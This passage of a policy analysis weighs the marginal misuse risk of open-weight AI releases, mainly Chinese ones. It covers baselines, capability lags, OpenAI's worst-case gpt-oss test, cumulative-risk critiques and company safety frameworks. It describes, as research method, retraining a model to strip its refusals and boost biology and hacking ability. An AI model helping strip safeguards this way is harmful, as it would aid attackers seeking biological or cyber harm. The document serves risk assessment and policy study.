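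The right baseline depends on the decision. When Moonshot decides whether to publish a model's weights, it should compare the model with the best open model from any country. A government that wants to know what Chinese developers have collectively added should exclude all their models from the baseline.

Attackers also have to know about the alternative and be able to use it. A criminal may choose a famous model over a more dangerous one, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in London. If only half the attackers in the example knew about the other Chinese model and the rest had no AI, the average success rate without the new model would be 2%, not 3%, so a well-known new model would add twice as much. Williams and colleagues also warn that attackers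 might combine two models with different strengths, which a comparison with the single best alternative would miss.

### How far ahead the Chinese models are

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American one was Ergo, whose weights Amazon had released two days earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared both with closed models on an index of general capability from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It measured each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score.

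| Model | Score | Closed model that got there first | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Ergo | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |

The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag has grown by one day each day since. Chinese models have not always been the closest to the frontier. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek's R1.

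Other estimates of the overall lag are longer. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and says the capability gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. But attackers can't use a private model, so marginal uplift depends more on the gap between K3.1 Pro and Ergo than on either model's distance from the frontier.

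That gap is about three months. Before Amazon released Ergo, the gap in points was at least as wide, because no earlier American open model scored higher than Ergo. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture at Harvard, lists the key open-weight releases since 2023. All those from 2023 were American or French, and all four from February to August 2026 were Chinese. Lambert chose which releases counted as key, but the list fits CAISI's view that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model anywhere when it came out.

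Chinese developers can therefore collectively raise attackers' chance of success with open models even if each developer adds little. Suppose three Chinese models each give attackers a 4% chance of success, and the best American open model gives them 3%. If any one of the Chinese models disappeared, attackers would switch to another and nothing would change, so each developer could truthfully claim that its own model added nothing. If all three disappeared, attackers would switch to the American model and succeed 9.5 fewer times per 1,000 attempts, assuming 95% compliance.

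We can also think of the Chinese models' contribution as a head start. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and an equally good American model arrives after three months, the Chinese models add about 2.4 successes in total. But if Chinese developers keep their lead by releasing better models, those models add 9.5 successes every year.

These figures are based on the assumption that American companies would have released the same models without Chinese competition. That is doubtful, because OpenAI cited Chinese models as part of its case for releasing gpt-oss.

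### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. They retrained the larger version in two ways.

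They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its ability on general tests. This attacker's q in the formula is therefore about 1. They then tried to raise the model's chance of success by training it on biology with a web browser and on 264 hacking puzzles.

For biology, they compared the result with three open models, all of them Chinese: R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was:

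- about level with Kimi K2 on unwritten laboratory knowledge
- slightly better than R1-0528 at finding errors in laboratory procedures
- too close to all three to separate on long questions about biological threats
- clearly better than all three at working out why an experiment had failed

gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than R1-0528 with a browser on outside tests by SecureBio. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology, but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests.

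Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the Chinese models. A determined attacker could have improved those too, so the test probably overstated what gpt-oss added. It could instead have understated gpt-oss's contribution if the researchers did not find the best way to retrain it, and they acknowledged that their training data was small and left out many skills.

The study provides much less evidence about marginal uplift in hacking, because it compared gpt-oss only with OpenAI's closed model o3 on those tests. The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3, and every model failed all the simulated network attacks unless it had hints. Specialist training hardly helped, and the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

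Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticised OpenAI for relying on a "moving target" and internal rules, without external oversight. It also reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks, without comparable evaluations. OpenAI at least published a serious attempt to measure the worst case, which is more useful than a refusal rate.

Open models have since become much better at hacking, as Kimi K3's simulated break-in and GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits show. The general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back are ones every developer wants to fix for ordinary customers, so a model can get better at hacking without any training in it.

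The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence about the risk of releasing a new model now. Releasing gpt-oss today would add almost no risk, since attackers already have better open models. But a developer that ran OpenAI's comparison against today's best open models could pass with a far more dangerous model than gpt-oss.

### Many small steps

Critics of marginal risk say its main flaw is that small increases can add up. Suppose attackers succeed 1% of the time without AI, and a rule allows any release that adds less than one percentage point over the best existing model. If ten models come out in turn and each adds half a point, every release passes, but attackers end up succeeding 6% of the time.

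*Marginal Risk is BS*, a post in the newsletter The Real AI, points out that a developer could also get a large improvement past the rule by releasing it in smaller pieces. Its example is ten companies that each increase the risk by 1% a month, for a total of 10% a month. If that compounded for a year, the risk would more than triple.

Several reviews of AI risk management share this concern. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that making open-weight releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones is a "slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers use inconsistent baselines and that shifting baselines can hide a rise in total risk.

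One reply is that risks from different models don't simply add up. If ten companies release equally capable models in the same month, an attacker needs only one of them, and the other nine add little risk. A commenter made a similar point about the post's argument, using an invented case in which most of the danger came from the first developer, and the post's author accepted the point. This weakens the example of the ten companies, but not the example of ten successive improvements.

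The post also compares AI developers to two careless virus laboratories, each with a 1% chance per month of starting a pandemic. It rightly says that the second laboratory can't excuse itself by pointing to the first. A marginal test wouldn't excuse it either, because its accidents would nearly double the total risk. Misuse is different because attackers can choose between models and may need only one good one, so a second model may add less risk.

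Defenders can improve too. If companies patched their software fast enough to cut the attackers' success rate by half a point after each release, the rate would not rise over successive releases. This is more plausible in hacking than in biology, where Amodei feared that a defence could take years.

The best reply is to keep the marginal test and add a limit on total risk. Wallace and colleagues themselves recommended also considering absolute risk, so that a series of open releases doesn't reach a dangerous level through small steps. In the example of ten models, a 3% limit would have stopped the fifth. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether their baseline includes existing AI models and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

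A limit works only if every developer observes it, because once one publishes weights that exceed it, another achieves little by holding back a similar model. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that companies may behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to, so if each company expects the others to ignore the limit, they may all ignore it.

### Rivals' releases in company safety rules

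Several American companies have written comparisons with other models into their safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs stronger protection. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with such a framework in October 2025 referred to rivals' models, explicitly or implicitly.

| Company | How other models enter the framework |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
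| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards in a similar case, because its own added risk would be small |
| Google DeepMind | It may relax the security of a model's weights if public models with weaker security are about as capable |
| Meta | A model reaches the critical level only if a threat would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
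| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

The three Chinese models pose a problem for Meta's rule. If two models could each enable the same attack, neither is essential to it, so both could stay below the critical level.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* counts a model's help only when it is "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools". Williams and colleagues think this baseline might include other companies' models. If Amazon reads it that way, the test would have been easy for Ergo to pass, because K3.1 Pro was already available and more capable overall. Chinese releases may therefore make it easier for American companies to publish open models, which then become part of the baseline for judging the next Chinese release.

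In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI attached four conditions to its clause. It promised to confirm rigorously that the risk had changed, acknowledge any adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last promise would be easy to keep if the rival were GLM-5.3, which Anthropic described as having no meaningful safeguards. The condition about severe harm is harder to meet. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

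Anthropic has since rewritten its rules. It says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the previous policy committed it to keeping absolute risk acceptable regardless of what other developers did. That is not quite right, because the May 2025 version already included the clause in the table. The new policy puts more emphasis on the total risk from all developers, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet its industry-wide recommendations by itself.

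The new policy also makes it harder for Anthropic to rely on the marginal argument without saying so. If Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on the argument to go ahead, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and the trust that helps oversee it must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from models others have released.

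Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these comparisons reliably, because they often can't see a rival's safeguards or measure its model properly. That objection is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. A bigger problem is that the leading closed models are still ahead. Suppose everyone already has a Chinese model with a 4% success rate, and a closed company with a 5% success rate model relaxes its safeguards, raising the share of attackers who can use it from a tenth to half. That would add four successes per 1,000 attempts. A company could avoid this by relaxing safeguards only on models that open ones have already matched, but that would still make misuse easier for people who would never look for an open model.

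### What this means for hacking

Some Chinese releases have probably added a good deal to what hackers could already do with open models, and others very little. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was far better than its predecessor at developing attack code, so the release of its weights probably gave attackers significant additional help. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro probably added little, since DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored slightly higher on Moonshot's own hacking test.

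Chinese developers have probably added more as a group than most of their releases have individually. CAISI thought even GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out. The three-month gap between K3.1 Pro and Ergo is only a rough guide to the group's effect because it measures general capability. Models with similar overall scores can differ greatly at hacking. Testing Ergo and GLM-5.3 on the same exploit tasks would give a much better estimate.

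Better refusals would have prevented only a small part of this, because q would stay close to 1 for criminal groups. Developers can do more by delaying release of the weights while defenders use the model to find and fix flaws, as long as no equally capable open model is already available.

### What this means for biology

The contribution of Chinese models is much harder to judge in biology. AI did not help novices overall in the largest laboratory trial, so the difference between two open models may be close to zero for them. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also had similar scores on weapons-related knowledge. On this evidence, one more Chinese model probably adds little.

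But a difference too small to measure could still matter. A trial would need about 8,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6% in the share who complete a laboratory task. The largest trial had about a hundredth as many people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten groups try to cause a pandemic that would kill a million people, and a new model raises each group's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. If 95% of the groups can get the model to comply, it adds 9,500 expected deaths. Safeguards that cut that share to 60% would prevent 3,500 of those deaths, although they would have little effect on a group skilled enough to remove them.

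The most important open release in biology would be the first one that can help a novice through the laboratory work. Refusals in models without that ability protect against little. Once one such model is available, a test of what each similar model adds to it would show almost nothing. A developer would therefore have to test for the ability before publishing the weights, by retraining a copy of the model to remove its refusals and comparing people who use that copy with people who have no AI.
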